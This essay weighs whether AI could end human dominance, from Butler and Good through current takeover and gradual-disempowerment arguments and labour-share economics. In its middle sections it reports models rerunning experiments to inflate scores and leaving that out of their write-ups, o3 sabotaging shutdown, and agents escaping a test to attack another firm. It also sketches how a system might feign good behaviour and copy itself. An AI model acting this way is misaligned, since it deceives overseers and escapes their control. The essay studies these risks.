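# Whether humanity will remain the dominant species on Earth, and what stagnation would mean as the alternative

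## What it means to be the dominant species, and how the question arose

Humans have more say than any other species over what happens on Earth. They decide which forests stand and how many cattle live, and their activity is also largely responsible for changes nobody chose, such as global warming. Artificial intelligence (AI) could end this dominance. Companies are building machines that already outdo people at many kinds of intellectual work, and some of these companies aim to build machines that outdo people at nearly all of it. If they succeed, humanity may lose control of the Earth's future. If governments stop them, humanity may keep control but forgo much of the knowledge and wealth that AI would have produced, and a long enough stop could lead to stagnation, an extended period with little or no growth in technology and output per person. People might also build very capable AI and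 remain in charge of it.

In this debate, the dominant species is the one with the deciding influence over what happens on Earth, including the fate of other species. The essayist Sam Ginn describes much the same thing in *To become truly intelligent, machines depend on human ingenuity* as an "apex species driving the planet's destiny". Numbers and strength count for little under this definition. Ants outnumber people and elephants are stronger, but neither determines what happens to other species. Dominance also doesn't require a plan. Humanity's influence is the sum of many separate decisions by governments, firms and households, and humanity could lose its dominance without anyone seizing it.

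People who argue about AI often conflate three different losses. Extinction is the death of every human. Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to command resources or shape outcomes, whether or not they survive. The third loss is that humans stop being the most intelligent beings on the planet, which doesn't by itself determine whether either of the others happens. Extinction would end human dominance, but dominance can also end while people live on, even in comfort. People might lose the final say over the planet and still own property and run their own towns, which would fall well short of disempowerment.

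Domestic animals are the usual example. A house dog eats better than its wild ancestors did, as Ginn observes, but has no influence on how many dogs there will be or what breeders do to them. Its welfare depends on somebody else's goodwill or need. For this reason, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening prospect. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked readers to think of the ways people relate to animals, which range from keeping pets to factory farming.

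Vinge thought that greater intelligence brings dominance, and that a machine far cleverer than people would no more be their tool than people are the tools of rabbits. But this comparison assumes that the machine has goals of its own, and rabbits had no part in designing humans, as people do in designing machines. Ginn agrees that inventiveness rather than strength made humans dominant, but holds that intelligence is not enough without consciousness and intention, and that language models lack both. The claim about intention is less convincing now that AI systems pursue goals through long series of steps. Whether they are conscious is a separate question, and a machine's influence over the world may not depend on the answer.

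### From Butler's letter to Good's machine

The worry that machines will replace humans as the dominant species is older than the computer. In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines* argued that people were making their own successors in "the supremacy of the earth". Butler noted that machines had developed from the lever to the great steamships far faster than animals or plants develop. He thought machines were selected for their usefulness to people, much as living things are shaped by natural selection, so clocks might one day go extinct because of watches. Engineers kept adding self-regulating parts, and he expected these to do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He predicted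 that people would eventually stand in the same relation to machines as horses and dogs do to people.

Butler's satire contains a real argument. He expected the machines to be kind masters because they would need people to build, feed and repair them, much as people need their livestock. That kindness would last only as long as the need, as Butler himself saw. He allowed that machines might some day reproduce without help, and remarked that humans had an interest in bringing that about. He also described how humans could lose dominance without being attacked. Each day more people tend machines or spend their working lives improving them, and nobody ever decides that machines should rule.

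Butler's letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. If people cannot do it, he wrote, their servitude has already begun. But dependence does not necessarily mean servitude, since a city can depend completely on its water pipes and still decide where they run.

Butler later recalled that the letter was the first part he wrote of *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel about a country that has rid itself of machines. Centuries before the story opens, a professor there convinced the public that machines would supplant the human race. In his treatise, which appears in the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, he fears the speed at which machines are changing rather than any existing machine. He wants people to check them while they still can, even if that means destroying some that he admits are harmless. He also doubts that it will ever be safe to rely on a machine's moral sense. The Erewhonians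 took his advice, which led to a long civil war that reportedly halved the population. The machines' opponents fought with the most advanced weapons they could invent. After winning, they outlawed further invention and kept only machinery that had been in use for more than 271 years, a figure they reached by haggling. Their ban is an early depiction of a halt, meaning an enforced stop to development with no fixed end.

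Butler did not explain how a machine would come to surpass a human mind, beyond the general drift of evolution. Irving John Good offered an explanation a century later. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War and had helped build and program some of the earliest electronic computers. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) reasoned that the main obstacle was making a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, people could then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and with a little more, a baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one. Good guessed that this would all happen in 1978. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because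 several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the two machines would hold a summit and join together.

His better-known paper followed in 1965, and Vinge quotes its central passage at length. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Writers now usually speak of superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Good's reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't establish how much better each generation of machines would be or how long each would take to build. Much depends on both, including whether people would have time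 to react.

Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an early statement of the problem of alignment, the degree to which an AI system, or a social system such as a market, does what humans want. The filmmaker James Barrat, who spoke to Good's friends after his death, points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage tend to drop the condition. They also drop the opening sentence of Good's paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which declares that human survival depends on building the machine early. Together, the two sentences suggest that Good feared going without the machine but also saw danger in it. His assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the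 intelligence explosion, and in an unpublished note of 1998 Good suspected that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to human extinction.

Good was badly wrong about the timing. In 1965 he still thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. He was more accurate about its design, which he expected to include "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks.

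### De Garis and the three camps

Hugo de Garis (1989), an Australian AI researcher, predicted in *What If AI Succeeds?* that one question was likely to dominate twenty-first-century politics: "Who or what is to be the dominant species on this planet?" He called the future machines artilects (short for "artificial intellects") and asked for a world conference about them. By 1997 his names for the opposing sides, Cosmists and Terrans, were in circulation. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised an interview in which de Garis imagined the builders of artilects fleeing into space and their opponents chasing them.

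De Garis set out the whole dispute in a 2008 conference paper, *The Artilect War*, which begins by comparing the processing rates of brains and computers. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that signal at up to 10 bits per second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits per second. A hand-held object that stored one bit on each atom would hold about 10²⁴ bits. If every atom could switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object would process some 10³⁹ bits per second. De Garis gives a figure of roughly 10⁴⁰, which is 10²⁴ times the brain's rate, and 10⁵² for a computer the size of an asteroid. He concedes that processing speed is not intelligence. The supercomputers of 2008 were already close to his figure for the brain but nowhere near human intelligence. He counted on neuroscience to supply what was missing.

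He expected humanity to divide into three groups over machines like these. Cosmists want to build artilects. They see human concerns as petty beside a universe billions of years old, and creating a higher form of being is something like a religion to them. They also have the support of industry and the armed forces, because no defence ministry can risk letting a rival get ahead. Terrans want to prevent artilects from ever existing. They argue that nobody can predict how such complex machines will behave, and that a machine that came to regard people as pests could easily wipe them out. They also think it unfair that the Cosmists are risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. Some of them propose this as a compromise, but the Terrans reject it because they see little difference between an advanced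 cyborg and an artilect.

De Garis argues that the Terrans will go to war with the builders of artilects because, once artilects exist, it will be too late to fight them. The Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves. De Garis expected the war late in this century, with billions dead. He got that number by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three points are a poor basis for the estimate, and no war since 1945 has come near the curve. The argument for a first strike also depends on a visible deadline, which the Terrans would never face if machines gained influence gradually, as Butler imagined.

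De Garis used to end his talks with a vote on whether to build artilects, or godlike machines, even though they might destroy humanity. The split was usually between 60/40 in favor and 60/40 against. He gives no counts, and his audiences were not a representative sample of the public. Still, the votes suggest that listeners who had just heard both cases found the choice hard, and de Garis reports being torn himself.

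Much of de Garis's technical forecast is out of date. He expected storage of one bit per atom by about 2020, and no commercial memory comes close in 2026. He also thought that brain-like machines would be too complex to design and that engineers would have to evolve them with genetic algorithms, programs that copy, vary and select candidate designs. At the time, he was directing a four-year project in China to build an artificial brain from 15,000 evolved modules. The systems that did arrive came mostly from another method, in which a program adjusts the connections of one large network step by step to reduce its errors on vast amounts of data. They needed neither atomic memory nor a complete science of the brain. The Terran argument that artilects would be unpredictable still applies. De Garis based it on their being evolved, but trained networks are hard to predict too. Barrat calls them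 black boxes, because people can inspect their inputs and outputs without understanding what happens in between.

### AI in December 2026, and five possible outcomes

AI systems now work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also solve famous problems in mathematics. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that came out of work with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Agents still fail more often than they succeed at ordinary paid work. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), the best agent matched a human professional on 2.5% of real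 freelance projects; *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for the company's newest public model. They can also fail at invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that two models could not devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. People own these systems and decide where they run, so humans are still dominant. But people have not always kept control of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 agents in a test at the company OpenAI had joined an attack on another firm, Hugging Face, although the test was supposed to isolate them.

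Most of what people have feared or proposed since Butler falls under one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | Who has the deciding influence afterwards | An early version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of dominance | AI systems seize control within a short time, against human wishes | Machines; humans may be extinct | What the Terrans fear in de Garis |
| Gradual loss of dominance | People hand over one task after another until little depends on human decisions | Machines, or institutions that run on them | Butler's letter |
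| Loss of dominance by consent | People choose to give way to machines or to merge with them | Machines, or people who have become partly machine | What the Cosmists and Cyborgs want in de Garis |
| Halt | Governments enforce a stop to the development of more capable AI | Humans | The ban on machines in *Erewhon* |
| Human control of very capable AI | People build the machines, and the machines do what people want | Humans, with machines to help them | The single machine under the United Nations in Good |

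Several of these outcomes could involve an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A sudden takeover that kills everyone clearly qualifies. Butler's contented, domesticated humanity arguably does too, because people who are well fed but can never again decide anything important have lost most of what they might have become. A halt could also qualify if it never ended, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential risk.

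One outcome can also lead to another. People who control very capable AI may come to rely on it until their control is only nominal, and it could be hard to tell afterwards whether they consented to this. If governments stop enforcing a halt, the other four outcomes become possible again.

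## How smarter machines could take control suddenly

The argument that machines could take control suddenly has five claims. First, AI speeds up AI research, so progress accelerates. Second, the resulting systems become better than people at planning and science. Third, their goals differ from what people want. Fourth, almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and keep running. Fifth, once a system has done so, people cannot undo the result. If only the first claim is false, a takeover could still happen, but people would have more warning. If any of the other four is false, the argument fails, although humans could still lose influence without a seizure of power.

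The best-known proponents of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a shorter statement they helped write, concludes that human extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a treaty to stop superintelligence from being built.

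### AI that does AI research

The process Good described, in which machines design better machines, is now called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, an AI system designs its own successor without human help. Anthropic said in June 2026 that this had not happened yet but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", according to The Decoder.

A partial speed-up has already begun. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving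 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main measurement, which is that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

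Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the rate of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. If methods supplied a fraction *f* of earlier progress, they must improve (1 + *f*)/*f* times as fast, which is 3 times if *f* is one half and 2.5 times if *f* is two thirds. Finding methods also takes experiments, which need computing power. In the simple formula Cotra uses, if that computing power is fixed, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate requires nine times the labour. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out. Cotra roughly estimates that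 AI now multiplies researchers' labour by 10, and Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at 12.

If these gains compound, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Judgment is the obvious candidate for a bottleneck, since deciding what to try and what to believe may be harder than writing code and running experiments.

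*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested some of this judgment. It gave models eight AI research tasks that had no solutions online, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model described experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out and reported the results. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. At least two attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard. A model scores 2 if it needs 10 hours of computing to reach a result that took the human 20.

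The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The leading models' scores had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed at reaching a given result was therefore improving much faster than the quality of their final results.

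Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. None of the 540 submissions by models contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not have required original ideas. On four of the tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method, as is usual in real research, and the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

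The test by the research group Epoch AI did require invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each, cut them off from the internet and asked them for a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. Neither model matched a recent human method that they had not seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its own method slowed training, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Newer models that had probably memorised the human method still failed to match it, which suggests that they have trouble carrying out ideas as well as finding them.

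A single invention is a small sample, and Owen and Bye note that recent models did far better than models would have a year earlier. Together, the studies support a weak form of the first link, that AI greatly speeds up research that people direct. An intelligence explosion would probably need AI to direct research by itself, which the studies don't yet show but which may happen soon. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that the trend continues and that small experiments are a good guide to large ones.

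### Whether intelligence brings control

Bensinger and colleagues see no reason for AI to stop at the human level. They point out that in the board game Go, programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. Go is a favourable case because a program can play millions of games against itself, and every game has a clear result. Mathematics is similar now that computers can check proofs, and progress there has also been very fast. An AI planning to take over a country would have few attempts to learn from and no comparable way to check whether its plan was right.

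AI remains weaker at work that nobody can score automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard for an employee. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between easily verified and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, has long held that language models can't reach human-level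 intelligence, because they learn from text and lack a working understanding of the physical world. These are good reasons to doubt that AI could outwit humanity today, but weaker reasons to think it never will, since models have already closed many gaps that once looked as wide.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses what he calls the gorilla problem to explain what might happen if machines come to exceed people at planning and science. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do to their forests, because people are more intelligent. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy in a world with machines more intelligent than themselves. The physicist Max Tegmark similarly argued in 2026 that superintelligence amounts to a new species.

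But individual intelligence alone doesn't explain human dominance. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people had little influence over the fate of the planet. They came to farm and build steam engines because each generation inherited more knowledge than the last, not because their brains had grown. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), partly through stories of European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann et al., 2007) reports the results of giving the same tests to two-year-old children and to adult and young apes. The children were no better than chimpanzees at problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from others.

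If Henrich is right, intelligence alone would not make one machine dominant, because the machine would still depend on power stations and chip factories that people run. But machines may be able to accumulate culture more easily than people can. A language model is trained on much of what humanity has written down. Its developer can run thousands of copies at once and pass what one copy learns to all the others. A large population of machines that learn from one another could therefore become dominant even if no single machine were much cleverer than a gifted person.

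The comparison also has the same weakness as Vinge's with rabbits, because people are building the machines. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line by accident, as Russell himself remarks, whereas AI companies choose what their systems learn from, test them before release and can delete them. A weaker party can sometimes control a stronger one that it has created. Elected governments command armies that could overthrow them, and most of these armies never try. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and compare it to electricity and the internet. Tegmark's word does suggest too much, since a species reproduces on its own and gets its drives from natural selection, while people still decide which AI systems exist and how to train them. The comparison with armies is imperfect,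 though, because soldiers grow up in the society they defend and share most of its values. Designing AI systems protects people only to the extent that they can determine the systems' goals.

### Where a machine's goals come from

Developers train a modern AI system with a program that strengthens whatever internal connections lead to high-scoring behaviour, so they do not write its goals directly. A system can score well because it has the goals its developers intended, or because it has other goals that happened to earn the same score in training. The standard precedent is natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Bensinger and colleagues think it very likely that a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals for this sort of reason.

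LeCun replies that engineers can build systems whose every action must satisfy objectives and safety limits set by people. He says they can correct faults as they appear, much as they made jet engines reliable over decades. Today's models mostly do what users ask, which gives his view some support. But the systems companies sell don't have the design he proposes, and correcting faults as they appear works only if people survive the early ones.

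Current models sometimes pursue a high score at the expense of the work it is meant to measure. In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reran nearly identical training runs until luck produced a better number, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that Sol sometimes cheats. However, Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the leading models' official submissions, which they credit partly to careful instructions and task design.

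The designers did not want systems that cheat on tests, but training produced them, and the systems could describe the rule they were breaking. Cheating on a test is very different from wanting to rule the planet, but the third link requires only this kind of mismatch between what designers want and what training produces, not hostility to people. Nobody knows how large the mismatch would be in a much more capable system.

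### Resources and the off switch

A modest goal can be enough to make a machine resist its owners. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it has no fear of death. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are also useful for nearly any goal. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligent agents with very different final goals would therefore pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

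LeCun rejects the conclusion. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, his 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that the urge to dominate comes from evolution among social animals, not from intelligence. Machines never had to compete for mates or rank, so they need not have it. This is a good answer to people who imagine an AI that craves power, but Russell's robot keeps itself running without any such craving, because it has been given a task.

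A better objection is that some goals give a machine little reason to seek power. A robot whose goal is to deliver one cup of coffee in the next ten minutes gains little from owning a power station, and one that also aims to obey its owner gains nothing by disabling its off switch. The claim that most possible goals favour gathering resources is a weak reply, because developers do not pick goals at random. The danger is greatest with systems that pursue large, open-ended aims over long periods. Companies have commercial reasons to build such systems, since an agent that can run a business for a year is worth more than one that can write an email.

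Experiments on whether AI models resist shutdown are suggestive but hard to interpret. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research had models solve maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. The resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths problems. Palisade later found other models that sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to. Finishing the problems was reason enough to resist in all of these experiments, so no model needed a wish to survive.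 The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which METR investigated, was a more serious case of AI agents going beyond what their developers allowed.

### Whether people could take back control

People recover from most technological disasters because the disaster stops and they learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would be different because people would not get a second chance to control it. A system that understood its situation would have reason to behave well while people could still stop it, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of what it would do later. By the time it acted openly, it might have copied itself to many places and be able to think too fast for people to respond.

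Most of the early steps would happen on computers, where AI is already strong. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge (2026) and his co-author, both campaigners, cite OpenAI's admission that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking capabilities, the highest danger rating in its safety rules.

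A machine takeover of the internet would be a catastrophe, but people would still hold the power stations, the factories and most of the weapons. To keep running, the machines would need to build robots to do the work people do there, or persuade people to go on doing it. Kapoor and colleagues criticise the assumption that superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving fast, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change limits AI's effect on society. They want a broad set of defences in addition to alignment, and they consider resilience, society's capacity to absorb a shock and recover, the most neglected.

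Their argument is strongest against the idea that a system starting with nothing could take over in days. It is less reassuring about a system that people have already installed in their factories and armies, because each installation reduces the obstacles. An AI might also have human allies, willing or deceived. Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill one another. A group that seized power with AI might later find that it could not control the AI. To call resilience neglected is also to admit that much of the protection does not exist yet.

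### How likely experts think it is

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of a version of this chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written in 2021. He gave a probability to each of six steps, assuming that the earlier ones held. It would be possible to build the relevant systems by 2070 (65%), and people would have strong incentives to do so (80%). Aligned systems would be much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones (40%). Some misaligned systems would seek power in damaging ways (65%), this would grow until it disempowered humanity (40%), and the result would be an existential catastrophe (95%). The product is about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The method is transparent, but the result is sensitive to disagreements about individual steps. Changing both 40% figures to 80% raises it to about 20%.

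Other estimates are personal judgments whose reasoning is less visible. Franzen reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%. He did so after the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Bensinger and colleagues quote two estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI: a 10% chance within 20 years, which he offered as a reasonable figure for governments, and a chance of more than 50%, with no date. None of these estimates is about the systems already in use. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, though METR thought the models might already have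 crossed an early warning threshold.

Survey estimates are typically lower but vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The two groups debated for months without moving much closer. Skill at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to an unprecedented event, and people who choose to study AI risk may have been more worried about it from the start.

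## How humans could lose control gradually

People could also lose control slowly, much as Butler imagined. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, and they set out the argument in a paper of that name in January 2025. In their account, firms, governments and households replace people with AI, each for a sensible reason, and people lose their influence along with their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

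1. Large social systems such as the economy and the state serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
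4. Where a system already rewards behaviour that is bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make failures in the others worse.
6. If several fail together, the result could be the disempowerment of humanity. In the extreme, people might be unable to feed themselves, which would be an existential catastrophe.

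The most original idea here is that people have influence because they are necessary. A government has reasons to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content if it needs them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. No large society has ever been able to do without its people, so nobody knows how much their good treatment depends on being needed. Being needed is not enough to ensure good treatment, since plantation owners in the American South needed the people they enslaved and treated them brutally. Labour gives people influence when they are free to withhold it, as strikers do. AI could make strikes useless even where people kept the right to strike.

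*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A society that relied on AI for almost everything but could still change course would not meet this standard.

### Wages and the ownership of machines

The economy serves people today because they are both its workers and its customers. Firms have to pay people to work, and people spend their wages on what they want, so firms that produce it prosper. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to other tasks. If AI could do nearly every task more cheaply, workers would have few other tasks to move to. An early sign that the economy was ceasing to serve people would be a steep fall in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Later, a growing share of production might be things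 that AI companies sell to one another, such as chips and electricity, and people might be outbid for land and energy.

A falling labour share can leave workers richer or poorer, depending on how much output grows. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them to workers, who own no capital. AI then raises output to 2,000. If the labour share falls to 5%, workers earn 100, two-thirds more than before, but they matter much less as customers because they can buy only a twentieth of what the economy produces. This is relative disempowerment. If the share falls to 2%, they earn 40, a third less than before, which is absolute disempowerment. At 3%, they earn the same 60 as before.

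| Case | Wages | Workers' other income | Workers' total | Share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: output 100, labour share 60% | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| Output 2,000, labour share 5% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 5% |
| Output 2,000, labour share 2% | 40 | 0 | 40 | 2% |
| Output 2,000, labour share 2%, workers own a tenth of the capital | 40 | 196 | 236 | 11.8% |
| Output 2,000, labour share 2%, workers receive a 50% tax on capital income | 40 | 980 | 1,020 | 51% |

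The result depends heavily on who owns the capital and what the government does with taxes. If workers owned a tenth of the capital, they would be almost four times as rich as before AI, even at the 2% share. But most of their income would depend on property rights and tax laws rather than on work that somebody needed.

AI's effect on wages depends on how closely it can substitute for people. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI that complements human work raises wages but reduces the labour share, because output grows faster than pay. If AI is a perfect substitute for workers in that model, wages fall. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages, at least for now. It reports that the American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. That decline predates today's AI agents, so a falling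 labour share does not by itself prove that AI is disempowering people.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models the extreme case in which AI can do every essential task. In the model, output requires both physical capital, including computers and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. As long as some essential tasks still need people, workers move into those tasks, become the scarce input and keep a substantial share of income. Once AI can do all the tasks, labour's share tends to zero. The share that goes to AI software eventually tends to zero too, because AI can expand to fill whatever hardware exists. Hardware becomes the bottleneck, and nearly all income goes to its owners.

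There are few such owners. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, according to figures that Growiec and colleagues cite. For publicly traded shares, the score is above 0.9. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models how this inequality could affect households. In one case, automation raises total consumption, but low-skilled households with few assets consume less than they would have without it. Preventing automation would protect their wages but cut total consumption by about 15%.

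Firms are unlikely to correct the problem themselves. A firm that replaces its workers saves their wages, but those workers have less to spend at other firms. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), if there are ten equal firms, each bears only a tenth of the sales lost through its own layoffs, so each automates more than would be best for all ten. Even if the firms could negotiate freely, they would not solve this, because each does better by automating, no matter what the others do.

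Growiec and colleagues therefore favour policies aimed at capital. A government could tax capital income and use the money to pay everyone a basic income, or it could give everyone a share of the capital that they could not sell. They suspect that shared ownership would last longer, since wealthy owners would have reason to evade the tax and lobby against higher payments. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing the use of AI models instead, which would let countries without AI companies collect revenue too. In Growiec and colleagues' model, such a tax reduces inequality at first but eventually stops mattering, because income moves from software to hardware.

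### Governments that no longer need their people

Redistribution on this scale would make people more dependent on the state at a time when it needed them less. Irwin and colleagues point out that taxes on labour are the largest source of government revenue. They quote a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest fraction of national income that a government can raise from these taxes: (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the fraction of income that goes to capital and ε reflects how strongly taxable work shrinks in response to the tax. With ε set to 1 for illustration, the limit is 37.5% in the economy before AI and about 2% in the economy of 2,000 with a 2% labour share. That comes to 37.5 and about 39 units, so labour taxes would raise almost no extra revenue even though the economy was twenty times larger. The government would have to get the rest from the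 owners of AI, and it would have good reason to keep them happy.

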